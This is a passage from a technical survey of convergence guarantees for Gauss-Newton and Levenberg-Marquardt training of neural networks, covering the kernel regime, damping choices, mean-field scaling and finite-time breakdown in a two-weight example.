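A Levenberg-Marquardt step satisfies λs = −Jᵀ(r + Js). The length of the right-hand side is at least σ‖r + Js‖, so

‖r + Js‖ ≤ (λ/σ)‖s‖.

The true residual differs from r + Js by at most L‖s‖²/2. Squaring the sum of the two bounds gives

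‖r(w + s)‖² ≤ ‖r + Js‖² + (λL/σ + L²‖s‖/4)·‖s‖³.

This is the cubic growth condition with c = λL/σ + L²‖s‖/4. In the example at (1, 1), the step to (1 + t, 1 − t) violates the condition because it does not reduce the linearised residual. A Levenberg-Marquardt step s never moves in such a direction because it always has the form Jᵀa.

There seems to be a circularity, because c now depends on λ and Mishchenko's λ depends on c. It is harmless, because λ grows only like √c. Suppose that σ is a positive lower bound on the smallest singular value of Jᵀ at the iterates and β an upper bound on ‖J‖. Then λ is at most √(cβ‖r₀‖) and ‖s‖ is at most √(β‖r₀‖/c), and any constant c satisfying

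c ≥ 4L²β‖r₀‖/σ² and c³ ≥ L⁴β‖r₀‖/4

is large enough for every step. The residual then never increases, which in turn keeps the bounds on λ and ‖s‖ valid at the next step. In the two-weight network, starting from (1, 1), c = 4 is enough, although no c satisfies the condition for all directions. On the path from (1, −1), σ has no positive lower bound, so no fixed c works.

Mishchenko's theorem can therefore cover over-parameterised networks, provided that J keeps full row rank along the iterates. The theorem does not help to establish this, because it does not bound how far the weights travel. Under the small-residual condition, the basic argument already gives convergence without the cubic growth condition. For starting points that do not meet this condition, the theorem adds that, for a given damping rule, the residual decreases as long as σ stays away from zero.

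### How many steps to reach a stationary point

Without full row rank, the available guarantees bound the number of steps needed to bring the gradient norm below some ε. *Convergence and Complexity Analysis of a Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm for Inverse Problems* (Bergou, Diouane and Kungurtsev, 2020) uses damping λ = μ‖r‖² and adjusts μ with a ratio test like Moré's, raising it after every rejected step. It assumes a bounded Jacobian and a Lipschitz gradient. The algorithm takes about ε⁻² steps, up to a logarithmic factor, before either the gradient norm is below ε or the residual is close to that of the nearest stationary point. An approximate solution of the linear system is enough if it reduces the damped linear model at least as much as the best step along the gradient does. Under a local error bound, the algorithm also converges quadratically near an interpolating solution.

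In the over-parameterised case, the bound as printed is of order ε⁻⁴, not ε⁻², when the nearest stationary point has zero residual. Its constant contains the largest possible value of μ, which Bergou and colleagues limit only to a multiple of 1/ε² in that situation. A small change in the proof restores ε⁻². The algorithm can reject a step only if the damping μ‖r‖² is below a fixed constant, so the damping stays bounded even if μ does not.

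Mishchenko's assumptions of a bounded Jacobian and a quadratic bound on the linearisation error make the gradient Lipschitz on the level set, where the residual is at most ‖r₀‖. The theorem on cubic growth by Bergou and colleagues therefore applies wherever Mishchenko's does, and it gives a better rate. Mishchenko describes the two results as not directly comparable, on the grounds that only Bergou and colleagues assume a Lipschitz gradient.

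Yudin and Gasnikov also obtain ε⁻² with λ = L‖r‖ and a bounded Jacobian, without any assumption on its rank. The worst-case orders, without constants and logarithms, are:

| Method | Damping | Steps until the gradient norm is below ε | Value for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudin and Gasnikov | L‖r‖ | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Bergou and colleagues | μ‖r‖² | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Mishchenko, under cubic growth | √(c‖Jᵀr‖) | ε^(−5/2) | 100,000 |
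| Zhou and colleagues, true Hessian | based on gradient norms | ε^(−3/2) | 1,000 |

Gradient descent also needs ε⁻² steps in the worst case, so these bounds show no advantage for Gauss-Newton methods. That advantage appears in the theorems that assume full row rank.

The last row, from *A Regularized Newton Method for Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), has the best possible order for methods that use second derivatives of a function with a Lipschitz Hessian. The method needs the true Hessian, including the terms that Gauss-Newton drops. This matrix can have negative eigenvalues, so the algorithm must detect and follow any directions of negative curvature. Zhou and colleagues also explain why damping by the square root of the gradient norm is harder to analyse without convexity. The guaranteed decrease depends on the size of the next gradient, which may be much smaller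 than the current one. If the function is convex, the gradient cannot suddenly grow again afterwards, but in general it can.

Recent work has mostly reduced the computation per step while keeping the same type of guarantee. *Adaptive Hybrid Subspace Levenberg Marquardt Algorithm with Adequacy Monitor* (2026) computes each step within a small subspace and proves convergence to a stationary point. The proof needs extra assumptions about the subspace, because a subspace nearly perpendicular to the gradient would allow almost no progress. *A Modified Quasi-Newton Method for Unconstrained Optimization with Nonpositive Curvature Detection* (2026) obtains a Levenberg-Marquardt method by using JᵀJ as the second-derivative matrix in a more general algorithm, whose complexity bounds still apply.

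All of these bounds on the number of steps use constants that hold over a large region, and networks often have no such constants. *Inexact Levenberg-Marquardt methods under Hölder metric subregularity* (2025) notes that several of its results need only a locally Lipschitz gradient, but that its bound on the number of steps relies on a global constant. In the two-weight network, the points (a, 2/a) all have zero residual, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is a² + 4/a², which has no upper bound. The gradient is therefore not Lipschitz on the level set, and the Jacobian is unbounded there. The same problem occurs in wider networks when two hidden units share input weights and have output weights t and −t. Their contributions cancel for every t, but the derivatives with respect to their input weights grow in proportion to t.

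A lower bound on σ along the path would help here too. In Nesterov's method, the weights then travel at most 2‖r₀‖/σ, so the other constants have to hold only in a ball of that radius.

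## Wide networks near a random start

When the width m is large enough relative to the number of data points n, random initial weights satisfy the small-residual condition ‖r₀‖ ≤ σ₀²/(4L) with high probability. This provides the missing lower bound on σ, which then stays above σ₀/2 throughout training. Theorists call this the kernel regime because the tangent kernel K barely changes as the network learns. Theorems about this regime differ mainly in the activation function, damping and width they require.

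### Why width helps

Most of these theorems concern a network with one hidden layer and output

f(w, x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x),

where φ is the activation function and the sum runs over the m hidden units. Each output weight aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Training changes only the hidden weight vectors wⱼ, which start as independent Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in each entry.

In row i of the Jacobian, the block that belongs to unit j is aⱼφ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)xᵢ/√m. The entry of K = JJᵀ for data points i and k is therefore

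xᵢ·xₖ · (1/m) Σⱼ φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)φ′(wⱼ·xₖ).

This matrix contains an average over m independent random units, so it approaches a fixed matrix K∞ as m grows. Let κ∞ be the smallest eigenvalue of K∞. Then σ₀² approaches κ∞, so if κ∞ is positive, σ₀² does not shrink to zero as the network gets wider.

The Lipschitz constant L does shrink, because each hidden weight vector affects the output only through its own unit. For inputs of length 1 it is at most c√(n/m), where c bounds the second derivative of φ, and the small-residual condition becomes

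m ≥ 16c²n‖r₀‖²/σ₀⁴.

The initial outputs are of order 1 at any width, so ‖r₀‖² is of order n and the required width is of order n²/κ∞². For 100 data points with c = 1, ‖r₀‖ = 10 and σ₀² = 0.1, the formula gives 16 million hidden units.

### ReLU networks

The Jacobian J of a ReLU network is not Lipschitz continuous, so Zhang and colleagues use a weaker condition, that J stays within Cσ₀/3 of its initial value near the initial weights, for some C below ½. They prove that wide ReLU networks satisfy this condition with high probability.

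The convergence proofs assume that the inputs have length 1, that the targets are bounded and that no two inputs are parallel. For ReLU, the entry of K∞ for two inputs at an angle θ is cos θ·(π − θ)/(2π), and K∞ is invertible under these assumptions. Its smallest eigenvalue, κ∞, depends strongly on how well separated the inputs are. For two perpendicular inputs κ∞ is 0.5, but for two inputs 10 degrees apart it is 0.035.

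The theorem requires a width of at least a constant times n⁴/(κ∞⁴δ³), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. In the example with two inputs, reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees raises the required width by a factor of about 42,000.

The fourth powers come from counting sign changes. Zhang and colleagues show that the change in J is of order m^(−1/6), and a rough count of the sign changes gives the same exponent. Suppose the weights travel a total distance R.

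1. Unit j can change sign on input xᵢ only if wⱼ moves by at least |wⱼ·xᵢ|.
2. For any small threshold h, about 0.8hm units start with |wⱼ·xᵢ| below h, and at most R²/h² units move further than h. The number of sign changes on xᵢ is therefore at most about 0.8hm + R²/h². The best choice of h makes this of order (mR)^(2/3).
3. Each sign change alters one block of J by 1/√m. Over n data points, ‖J − J₀‖² is at most of order nR^(2/3)m^(−1/3).
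4. The distance R is of order √(n/κ∞). Keeping the change in J below a fixed fraction of √κ∞ then requires m of order n⁴/κ∞⁴.

A wider network allows a smaller C and so a step size η closer to 1. With C = 0.05, η can be 0.81, and the squared residual shrinks by a factor of at least five per step. Neither the rate nor the step size depends on κ∞. Zhang and colleagues compare this with results for gradient descent that allow step sizes of order 1/n and have a rate proportional to κ∞. Those results guarantee the same accuracy only after about n/κ∞ times as many steps.

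Their paper also gives a lower bound on κ∞ for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, but the bound cannot be right as printed because it grows like a positive power of n. Every diagonal entry of K∞ is ½, so the average eigenvalue is ½ and the smallest, κ∞, cannot be larger. Even if κ∞ were ½, n⁴/κ∞⁴ would be 1.6 × 10¹³ for 1,000 data points.

### Smooth activations and quadratic convergence

Cai and colleagues studied the same network with a smooth activation function, and full Gauss-Newton steps without a step size or damping. They proved that, with high probability, K is invertible at every step and

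‖r₊‖ ≤ (C/√m)‖r‖²,

where r₊ is the next residual and C does not depend on m.

The general bound for a full step, ‖r₊‖ ≤ L‖r‖²/(2σ²), has this form once L is replaced with c√(n/m). In the example with 100 points and 16 million units, L is 0.0025, and the first step reduces the residual from 10 to at most 1.25 and the second to at most 0.035. With 100 times as many units, the first step would reduce it to at most 0.125, and in the limit of infinite width, the first step would reduce it to zero.

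The quadratic rate depends on smoothness, which makes the linearisation error at most proportional to the square of the step length. This bound can fail when ReLU units change sign, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues guarantees only that the loss falls by a constant factor per step.

Cai and colleagues require a width of order n⁴/κ∞⁴ or n²d·log(n/δ)/κ∞², whichever is larger, where d is the input dimension. The second expression ensures that the initial kernel is close to K∞. The first is the square of the n²/κ∞² that the small-residual condition gives. The difference arises because their proof sketch bounds the length of the Gauss-Newton step by ‖Jᵀ‖·‖K⁻¹‖·‖r‖, although ‖r‖/σ is enough. Since ‖J‖ can be of order √n, the sketch overestimates the step length by a factor of up to about √(n/κ∞). The bound on the new residual grows with the square of the step length, because it multiplies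 the step length by the change in J, which is itself proportional to the step length. The residual bound is therefore too large by a factor of up to about n/κ∞. Since it shrinks like 1/√m as the width m grows, the required width is too large by a factor of up to about (n/κ∞)².

Cai and colleagues present their theorems "more as a motivation than a justification" for the algorithm, which they expect to work at much smaller widths than the theorems require. Both papers also analyse versions of the step that need less computation because they use mini-batches or an approximate Fisher matrix.

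### Damping set by the smallest eigenvalue

Semih Cayci analyses the damped method in *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks*. The network has the same form and a smooth activation function. Cayci subtracts the network's initial output, so that its output starts at zero, and multiplies the result by a constant α. The loss can be any function of the outputs that has a Lipschitz gradient and is ν-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least ν in every direction. Squared error has ν = 1.

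The weights follow a flow that replaces the matrix JᵀJ + λI with

(1 − ρ)JᵀJ + ρI,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and J is the Jacobian before multiplication by α. Setting ρ = 1 gives gradient flow, and letting ρ go to zero gives Gauss-Newton. For squared error and α = 1, this is the Levenberg-Marquardt flow with damping λ = ρ/(1 − ρ), sped up by a factor 1/(1 − ρ).

Let q be a quarter of the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start, so q = σ₀²/4. (Cayci writes λ² for this number, but here λ is the damping.) While the weights stay within σ₀/(2L) of the start, every eigenvalue of K is at least q. A component of the error with eigenvalue κ decays at a rate proportional to κ/((1 − ρ)κ + ρ), which increases with κ, so the slowest possible decay is at κ = q. The gap between the loss and its minimum is therefore at most its initial value times

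exp(−2νqt/(ρ + (1 − ρ)q)).

Choosing ρ = q/(1 + q) makes the exponent −ν(1 + q)t, so the rate is at least ν however badly conditioned the kernel is. In ordinary terms, this choice is damping λ = q. For squared error and q = 0.0001, the formula gives:

| ρ | Damping λ = ρ/(1 − ρ) | Guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient flow) | none, since JᵀJ drops out | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0198 |
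| q/(1 + q) | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |
| 0 (Gauss-Newton) | 0 | 2 |

The formula holds for any ρ while the weights stay in the region. Cayci's theorem, which proves that they do stay there, covers constant ρ up to q/(1 + q). The theorem requires α√m to be large enough. For squared error and inputs of length 1, the requirement is

α√m ≥ 4c√n·‖y‖/σ₀²,

where y is the vector of targets. This is exactly the small-residual condition for the scaled network.

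The fast rate has two drawbacks. The required α√m still grows like 1/σ₀², so if α stays at 1, the width must grow like 1/σ₀⁴, and halving the smallest eigenvalue of K quadruples the required width. The damping must also be chosen using this eigenvalue. In the table, a damping of about 0.01, which would normally seem small, gives a rate 50 times lower than damping equal to q.

With 1,000 data points and κ∞ = 0.1, the three theorems require the following widths, without constants and logarithms:

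| Theorem | Activation | Method | Order of the width | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ReLU | Gauss-Newton with a step size | n⁴/κ∞⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Cai and colleagues | smooth | full Gauss-Newton steps | n⁴/κ∞⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Cayci, α = 1 | smooth | damped flow | n²/κ∞² | 10⁸ |

### Is damping inevitable?

When p exceeds n, only the p×p form of the step requires damping, although Cayci calls damping "inevitable" in this case. The n×n form needs only an invertible K, and the proof shows that K is invertible along the whole path. Undamped Gauss-Newton also has the highest guaranteed rate in the table.

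Cayci also analyses adaptive damping, equal to a constant a times the current smallest eigenvalue of K. The guaranteed rate is then 2ν(1 + aq)/(1 + a), which increases as a decreases if q is below 1. Cayci warns that a very small a can cause numerical problems because the preconditioner becomes nearly singular, but this again applies to the p×p matrix. With damping q, that matrix has the eigenvalue q in p − n directions, so its condition number (the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue) is more than four times that of the undamped K. In the n×n form, damping of this size reduces the condition number by less than 20 per cent. A larger λ would help more with rounding errors, but it would slow the components with small eigenvalues.

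### From the flow to finite steps

Multiplying a flow by a constant changes its rate without changing its path, so a higher rate in continuous time alone does not show that a method is better. Cayci therefore also proves a discrete-time theorem. If ρ = q/(1 + q), the step size is suitable and the network is wide enough, each step reduces the gap between the loss and its minimum by a factor that does not get worse as q goes to zero.

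For squared error, the theorem's constants give a step size of about 1/12 when q is small, and a reduction in the loss of at least 1/24 (about 4 per cent) per step. The loss is therefore guaranteed to fall a thousandfold after 163 steps. This bound is conservative, since the small-residual condition guarantees that the first full Gauss-Newton step reduces the residual at least eightfold. The discrete theorem still shows that the rate is not just a result of rescaling time.

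Cayci tested the flows on two regression problems with 800 data points each. One used synthetic data with 16-dimensional inputs and a network of 10,800 weights. The other used California house prices and a network of 6,400 weights. The kernels were badly conditioned, and gradient flow converged slowly. The flows with constant damping based on σ₀ and with adaptive damping both converged fast, with very similar losses. The simulations used Euler steps of length 0.01, so they test the flows more than the method with practical step sizes.

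### Fewer weights than data points

When p is less than n, K is singular, but JᵀJ can be invertible. Cayci shows that the undamped flow then moves the outputs along a curved p-dimensional surface in the n-dimensional space of possible outputs, in the steepest downhill direction along that surface. If α is large enough, the loss converges at rate ν to its lowest value in a region around the start, regardless of the conditioning of JᵀJ. This value is usually not zero. Pairing hidden units to make the initial output zero does not work because paired units have proportional columns in J, which makes JᵀJ singular. Cayci subtracts the initial output instead.

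*Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (Zheng, Wang and Yang, 2026) extends this geometric argument to networks of fixed, finite width that represent functions. The method minimises an energy F in stages. The solution of each stage is the function u that minimises F[u] + ‖u − uₙ‖²/(2τ), where uₙ is the current function and τ is a small positive number. Within a stage, the weights follow a Gauss-Newton-type flow that provably converges exponentially to that solution. Over successive stages, the method approaches the minimum of F up to an error that depends on how well the network can represent each stage's solution.

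The framework therefore covers Gauss-Newton but not the over-parameterised problem, because it requires full column rank, which a network with more weights than data points cannot have on its training data.

Zheng and colleagues also assume that no weights outside a small ball around the current ones produce the current function, or functions arbitrarily close to it. As written, this assumption fails for any fully connected network with two or more units in a hidden layer, because swapping two units gives different weights with the same function, and the other assumptions imply that the swapped weights lie outside the ball. One can still prove that the flow converges within each stage, because a continuous path can leave the ball only through its boundary, and a small enough τ prevents this. But proving that the limit is the best choice among all weights, not only those in the ball, then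 requires a separate assumption.

### Newton's method in the infinite-width limit

Riedl and colleagues analysed a regularised version of Newton's method for networks with one hidden layer, in which training changes the output weights and biases as well as the hidden weights. They scale the output by 1/m^β, with β between ½ and 1. The loss is the squared error divided by 2n, and its matrix of second derivatives is

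JᵀJ/n + S, where S = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ∇²rᵢ.

Gauss-Newton drops S, which can have negative eigenvalues, so the Newton step may not be well defined without damping.

Wide networks avoid this problem. S consists of separate blocks, one for each hidden unit, and its size is at most of order m^(−β). The kernel K is of order m^(1−2β), so Riedl and colleagues shrink the damping at the same rate, setting it to γ/m^(2β−1) for a constant γ > 0. The ratio of S to the damping is then at most of order m^(β−1), which goes to zero as the network gets wider, so the influence of S disappears and the damped matrix is positive definite for large m.

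In the limit, each step moves the outputs by the step size times

B(γI + B)⁻¹(y − f),

where f is the vector of current outputs and B is the limit of the suitably rescaled kernel K/n. The matrix B(γI + B)⁻¹ is the "Newton neural tangent kernel". It has the same form as the matrix K(K + λI)⁻¹ in the Levenberg-Marquardt flow, and setting S to zero gives Levenberg-Marquardt directly, with a much simpler proof. In the related paper on physics-informed networks, Riedl and colleagues show that the regularised Newton and Gauss-Newton methods have the same infinite-width limit over any fixed number of steps.

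Each full Newton step multiplies an error component with eigenvalue κ of B by γ/(γ + κ), so the residual converges exponentially to zero. The small eigenvalues typically belong to rapidly oscillating parts of the target function, which is why gradient descent learns those parts slowly. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, the smallest is 0.001, and γ = 0.001, one full Newton step halves the slowest component, whereas gradient descent with step size 1 takes 693 steps to do so.

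Convergence is uniform over frequencies only if γ is small compared with the smallest eigenvalue, which tends to zero as the number of data points grows. A smaller γ requires a wider network, because S must stay small compared with the damping. The required width therefore depends on the smallest eigenvalue, as in Cayci's theorem. Riedl and colleagues note that a larger γ can be useful when the rapidly oscillating parts of the data are mostly noise.

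The infinitely wide network is linear in its weights, so the loss is exactly quadratic and its second derivatives are constant. With γ = 0 and step size 1, the network therefore fits the data in one step, and the quadratic convergence usually associated with Newton's method does not appear in the analysis. In the theorem of Cai and colleagues, the quadratic rate describes the error from the remaining nonlinearity, which vanishes as 1/√m.

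For a finite network, Riedl and colleagues bound the distance from the limiting outputs over a fixed number of steps by a constant times

m^(½−β) + m^(β−1) + log(2n)/√m.

The first term comes from the network's random initial output, which the limit treats as zero, and the second comes from the movement of the weights. At β = ¾ both terms are m^(−1/4), so a tenfold reduction in the error takes 10,000 times as many units. The constant depends on γ and the number of steps, so this bound, unlike the finite-width theorems for Gauss-Newton, does not cover training to zero loss at a fixed width.

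In experiments with 1,000 tanh units and 128 data points from a sum of sine waves, the regularised Newton method converged considerably faster than gradient descent and Adam, both per step and in computing time.

### A global minimum close to the start

Except in the under-parameterised case, these theorems guarantee a global minimum, and it lies close to the random start.

In the example with 100 data points and 16 million hidden units, the path is at most 2‖r₀‖/σ₀ = 63 long. The root-mean-square movement per unit is therefore at most 0.016, while each entry of wⱼ starts with a typical size of 1. For inputs of length 1, the root-mean-square change in a unit's input wⱼ·x is less than 2 per cent of its typical size. The outputs can still change by the required amount because each of the m units moves by an amount of order 1/√m and enters the output with a factor 1/√m, and these m contributions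 of order 1/m add up.

The activations of the hidden units are therefore almost the same after training as before. The network behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the derivatives of its output with respect to the parameters at the start of training, and fitting a linear model by least squares is a convex problem. Most of the work in the proofs is showing that the linear approximation stays accurate until the residual is zero.

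Cai and colleagues acknowledge that networks used in practice are far narrower than their theorem requires. Zhang and colleagues tested the linear approximation directly on images of the digits 4 and 9, using networks with two hidden layers. They plotted how the outputs moved as they increased the size of a single natural gradient step from 0 to 1. With 6,000 units per layer, the outputs moved almost straight towards the targets, as they would in a linear model. They also tested 100 units per layer, but reported the close match only for the wider network.

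The output scaling determines whether width has this effect. If the output is scaled by 1/m^β, L shrinks like m^(−β) and σ₀² scales like m^(1−2β), so the ratio L‖r₀‖/σ₀² in the small-residual condition scales like m^(β−1), as does the typical movement of each hidden unit. Both go to zero as m grows for every β below 1, fastest at β = ½. At β = 1 (mean-field scaling), neither shrinks with width, so the hidden features can change during training.

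## Networks whose features change

Under mean-field scaling, a network's output is an average over its m hidden units:

f(w, x) = (1/m) Σⱼ vⱼφ(uⱼ·x).

Here uⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, vⱼ is its output weight, and training changes both. The network's output is an average over units, so changing it by a fixed amount requires a typical unit's contribution to change by an amount that doesn't shrink as units are added. The hidden features and the tangent kernel K therefore change during training. Extra width no longer keeps σ away from zero, so a convergence proof needs another way to do so.

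### What the factor 1/m changes

Consider a network with m hidden units whose output is a scaled sum of the products vⱼuⱼ, trained on one data point with target 2. Half of the units start with weights (1, 1) and half with (1, −1), so the output starts at zero whether the sum is multiplied by 1/√m or 1/m. As the output rises to 2, the weights in the first half grow by some factor and those in the second half shrink by the same factor. Gradient flow, Gauss-Newton and Levenberg-Marquardt all follow this path at different speeds, because with one data point they all move the weights in the direction of Jᵀ.

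| Output factor | Units | Final weight size, first half | Final weight size, second half | Growth of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 100 | 1.104 | 0.905 | 2% |
| 1/√m | 10,000 | 1.010 | 0.990 | 0.02% |
| 1/m | any number | 2.058 | 0.486 | 124% |

The initial residual has norm 2. With the factor 1/√m, σ₀² is 2 and the Lipschitz constant L of the Jacobian is 1/√m, so the small-residual condition ‖r₀‖ ≤ σ₀²/(4L) holds when the network has at least 16 units. With the factor 1/m, σ₀² is 2/m and L is 1/m, so σ₀²/(4L) is 0.5 and the condition fails at every width. Training still succeeds in this example because K grows along the training path.

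According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), hidden units in larger networks under mean-field scaling move substantially and line up with the directions the targets depend on. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that a network with frozen features needs many more units to approach the infinite-width optimum, and that its individual features reveal nothing about the data.

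The scaling also affects the speed of training. The gradient of each unit's weights is of order 1/m, so gradient descent needs a learning rate proportional to m. Gauss-Newton doesn't need this correction, because K is also of order 1/m and its inverse cancels the factor. In Levenberg-Marquardt, the damping λ has to shrink like 1/m too. If λ is held constant, it is much larger than K in a wide network, and the method behaves like slow gradient descent. *On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width* (2023) derives scalings under which second-order methods continue to learn features as the width grows. It analyses the size of the updates but does not establish whether the loss reaches zero.

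From here on, the squared length of a change in the weights is averaged over the hidden units instead of summed. This multiplies K by m, making K of order 1, and leaves the undamped Gauss-Newton step unchanged.

### Exponential decay for as long as the flow lasts

Arbel and colleagues analyse Gauss-Newton for this kind of network, at finite width and in the limit of infinite width. Their loss ℓ is a function of the n outputs that has minimum value zero, is ν-strongly convex and has a Lipschitz gradient. The weights follow the flow

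dw/dt = −(JᵀHJ + εI)⁻¹Jᵀ∇ℓ,

where H is a positive definite n×n matrix, such as the identity or the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. The damping ε is optional and equals α times the smallest eigenvalue of K, for a constant α ≥ 0.

Their first proposition says that if this flow exists for all time, the loss converges to zero at the rate

ρ = 2ν/(h₊(1 + α/h₋)),

where h₋ and h₊ are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of H. With H = I and no damping, the rate is 2ν. The reason is short. When J has full row rank and α = 0, the Jacobian cancels and the outputs move at −H⁻¹∇ℓ, as if they were free variables. The loss therefore falls at a rate of at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/h₊, and strong convexity gives ‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ 2νℓ. With damping, an error component whose eigenvalue in K is κ keeps a share κ/(κ + ασ²) of its speed when H = I. Since κ is at least σ², this share is at least 1/(1 + α), so α = 1 at most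 halves the rate.

The rate ρ does not depend on the eigenvalues of K, but it does depend on the choice of H, which rescales time. For the mean squared error ‖r‖²/(2n), ν is 1/n, and the rate is 2/n if H = I but 2 if H is the second derivative of the loss in r, I/n.

Two other papers give similar conditional results. *The Challenges of the Nonlinear Regime for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the Gauss-Newton flow converges whatever the singular values of J, provided that J stays full rank during training. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (2024) states that Gauss-Newton is equivalent to Newton's method on the outputs when J has linearly independent rows. The other two propositions of Arbel and colleagues concern whether the rows of J stay linearly independent.

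### An interpolating solution through the output weights

The second proposition gives a formula for the interpolating solution that the output weights alone can reach. Let Φ be the m×n matrix of activations φ(uⱼ·xᵢ) at the starting hidden weights u₀, so that G = ΦᵀΦ/m is the matrix of averaged activation products from the definition of over-parameterisation. If G is invertible, the output weights

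v* = ΦG⁻¹y

fit the targets y exactly, because the outputs are then Φᵀv*/m = GG⁻¹y = y. (The formula in the paper's main text lacks the inverse, but the one in its appendix is correct.) The Gauss-Newton flow stands still at this solution, since r = 0 there.

G has rank at most m, so this argument needs at least n hidden units, a stronger requirement than n parameters. For Gaussian hidden weights, G is invertible at infinite width as long as no two inputs are parallel, and at finite width with high probability if m is larger than n.

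### The near-optimal start

The third proposition rules out breakdown if the output weights are already close to such a solution. Let g² be the smallest eigenvalue of G at the start and Λ the Lipschitz constant of ∇ℓ. For any radius R, let C_R be the largest rate at which J changes within distance R of the starting weights. If the activation function is twice continuously differentiable and

‖∇ℓ‖ < (νh₋ρ/(8Λn)) · min(R, 1/C_R) · min(g, g²)

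at the start, the flow exists for all time, the loss decays at the rate ρ, and the weights stay within R of the start. For the loss ½‖r‖² with H = I and no damping, the condition is

‖r₀‖ < min(R, 1/C_R) · min(g, g²)/(4n).

The proof tracks the pseudo-inverse J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ instead of σ. For the loss ½‖r‖², let a be the Frobenius norm of J⁺, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

1. The weights move at a speed of at most a‖r‖, and ‖r‖ = e⁻ᵗ‖r₀‖.
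2. When the weights move, a changes at a rate of at most a²C_R times their speed. So |da/dt| ≤ C_R a³e⁻ᵗ‖r₀‖.
3. Integrating gives 1/a² ≥ 1/a₀² − 2C_R‖r₀‖. If ‖r₀‖ < 1/(2C_R a₀²), the right-hand side stays positive, a stays finite and K stays invertible.
4. K is the sum of G and a matrix from the hidden weights that has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of K is at least g² at the start. Hence a₀² ≤ n/g².

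If step 3 used the largest singular value of J⁺, which is 1/σ₀, the requirement would be ‖r₀‖ < σ₀²/(2C_R), the small-residual condition with its best constant, 2. The third proposition is therefore the basic convergence argument with a requirement up to n times stricter, because it uses the Frobenius norm. The kernel-regime theorems meet the small-residual condition by using wide networks, which makes L small. Here L does not shrink, so r₀ has to be small instead.

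### How much the threshold allows

The threshold does not allow K to differ significantly from its initial value, although Arbel and colleagues stress that it may, and that R may be arbitrarily large. The weights move at most 2‖r₀‖a₀, which under the condition is less than g/(2√n·C_R). J therefore changes by less than σ₀/(2√n), or about 2 per cent of σ₀ for 500 data points. Increasing R does not help, because C_R can only grow with R. The kernel-regime argument allows σ to fall by half, so the third proposition permits less relative change in the kernel than the theorems it is meant to go beyond.

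The condition also becomes harder to satisfy as the width m grows. Distance is now an average over units, so a ball of radius R contains weights at which a single output weight has grown by R√m, and J changes very fast there. For a typical smooth activation, C_R therefore grows like √m and is infinite in the infinite-width limit, where the condition cannot hold. Even with the best choice of R, the threshold shrinks like m^(−1/4).

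This can be repaired because the flow never reaches those extreme weights. Under the Gauss-Newton flow, each unit's speed is at most proportional to the size of its own weights, plus a constant if φ(0) is not zero. If all the initial weights are bounded and the small-residual argument keeps σ from falling, every unit's weights stay bounded. The proof then uses the rate of change of J only at bounded weights, where it does not depend on m.

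The restriction on the size of the residual is more serious. With 500 targets of typical size 1 and an initial output of zero, ‖r₀‖ is about 22. Even if g, R and C_R were all 1, the theorem would require ‖r₀‖ < 0.0005, so the loss would have to fall by a factor of about two billion before the theorem applied.

Arbel and colleagues suggest reaching this point by training only the output weights. That problem is convex, and gradient descent solves it at a rate proportional to g², while a single linear solve gives the exact solution. But the linear solve leaves no error for Gauss-Newton to reduce, and training only the output weights does not change the features. For the two-weight network f(v, u) = vu with target 2, the condition at u = −1 and R = 1 is |r₀| < 0.25, so v must lie between −2.25 and −1.75, but the flow reaches the target from every start off the line u = −v.

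The theorem does not cover the paper's own experiments, in which the output weights start at zero. In those runs the smallest singular value of K rose during training, most clearly when the features changed, so K was not close to becoming singular. No one has yet proved that this value should rise.

### Finite-time breakdown

The two-weight network shows what a proof has to exclude. Its kernel is K = v² + u², and the Gauss-Newton flow is

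dv/dt = −ur/K and du/dt = −vr/K.

Multiplying the first equation by 2v and the second by 2u gives the same right-hand side, so v² − u² does not change along the flow. Since (v² + u²)² = (v² − u²)² + 4v²u²,

K = √((v² − u²)² + 4(vu)²).

The output vu is also known at every time, because r = r₀e⁻ᵗ. Together these two facts determine the whole path.

When training starts from (1, −1), v² − u² stays zero, so K = 2|vu| vanishes when the output crosses zero. This is the breakdown at t = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 described earlier. The speed |r|/√K grows like 1/√τ, where τ is the time left before the breakdown, so the path to the origin still has finite length.

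A slightly different starting point, (1.1, −1), avoids this. From there v² − u² stays at 0.21, so K cannot fall below 0.21. The weights move along a hyperbola that misses the origin. The output still crosses zero, at t = 0.438, because u changes sign, but v never falls below 0.458.

| Start | Smallest K | Speed as the output crosses zero | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, −1) | 0.21 | 4.4 | (1.452, 1.378) |
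| (1.01, −1) | 0.0201 | 14 | (1.418, 1.411) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | unbounded | breakdown at t = 0.405 |

Constant damping λ removes the breakdown, but training from (1, −1) still does not reach a global minimum. The weights stay on the line u = −v and shrink towards the origin like e^(−2t/λ). The origin is a saddle point of the loss, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2. A step from there to (0.1, 0.1) would lower the loss, but the flow never leaves the line. Reducing λ only makes the weights approach the saddle faster.

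The adaptive damping of Arbel and colleagues only delays the breakdown. With α = 1, K + αK = 2K, so the weights follow the same path at half the speed and still reach the origin, at t = 0.81.

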